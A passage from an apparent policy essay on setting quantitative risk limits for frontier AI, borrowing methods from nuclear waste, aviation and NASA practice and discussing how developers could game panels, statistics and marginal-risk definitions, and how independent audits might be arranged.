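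The rule also specifies how to treat uncertainty. *CARD34 Results of PA* (2006), a review by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the method used for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. Analysts draw a random value for every uncertain input, calculate a curve of the probability of exceeding each size of release, and repeat this many times. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean of the curves meets both limits. Analysts must also run enough repetitions, at least 299, to have a 95% chance that the highest curve exceeds the 99th percentile, and they must show the full range of curves. For radiation doses, the Code of Federal Regulations requires 95% confidence that both the mean and the median meet the limit. When the dose estimates have a long upper tail, their median is below their mean, so the median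 requirement will seldom change the result.

The 95% covers only the error from running too few simulations, as in the rules for aircraft fuel tanks. Compliance depends on the mean. An AI version might allow a yearly probability of 10⁻³ for damage above $100 billion and 10⁻⁵ for damage above $1 trillion. SaferAI's cyberattack models already produce distributions of damage that an analyst could compare with such limits. Analysts could not yet do the same for loss of control over an AI system, because they don't even have an agreed list of scenarios.

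### Who sets the statistic and who calculates

In the five-expert case, a company that may choose the statistic after seeing the estimates will choose the median. If it has to use the mean, it can still choose the panel, and adding seven experts who say 10⁻⁴ lowers the mean from 2.2 × 10⁻³ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, which passes. Cooke and Goossens recommend that everyone agree on the method for combining opinions before anyone knows the result. Anyone who then rejects the result must show a flaw in the method. For AI, that agreement would also need to cover how the panel is selected.

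A company can also exploit how the limit is defined. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers often measure marginal risk, the increase over some baseline such as a competitor's model. If the limit of 10⁻³ applies to that increase and five successive models each add 8 × 10⁻⁴, every release meets the limit, but the total added risk is 4 × 10⁻³. A limit on each company's total risk avoids this, although ten companies at the limit would together create a risk of about 1% a year. The regulator has to decide how much risk the whole industry may impose and divide it among the companies, as British regulators divided Concorde's allowable risk among its failure conditions.

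NASA's proposed division of labour could work for frontier AI. In the scheme that Dezfuli and colleagues describe, a higher body sets the tolerable risk. The office managing the supplier turns it into a requirement and specifies how to do the analysis. The supplier does the analysis, and the office checks it. Carpenter and colleagues would split the analysis further, with one group writing scenarios and an independent group estimating their probabilities. These proposals suggest that an AI regulator should set the limit, the statistic and the pooling method, the developer should supply test results and access, and an independent body should question the experts and calculate the result.

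Developers would still supply most of the evidence under this arrangement, so it would still draw on their knowledge of their models. They would lose only the decision about what counts as passing. Independence is hard to secure, however. Ziosi and colleagues note that in many early "external" audits of AI, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication. They list proposed remedies, including pooled funding, auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

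Regulators' other interests can influence how they calculate risk. The Dutch ministry has delayed safer calculation rules because they would affect land use, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI might prefer a lenient statistic. Publishing all five estimates, as the National Research Council suggests for earthquake experts, would at least let outsiders see which statistic produced the verdict.

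No authority can yet impose any of this on all developers. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB-53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared minimum. They see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB-53 as possible routes to enforcement, once an authority can compel audits and punish unsupported claims.
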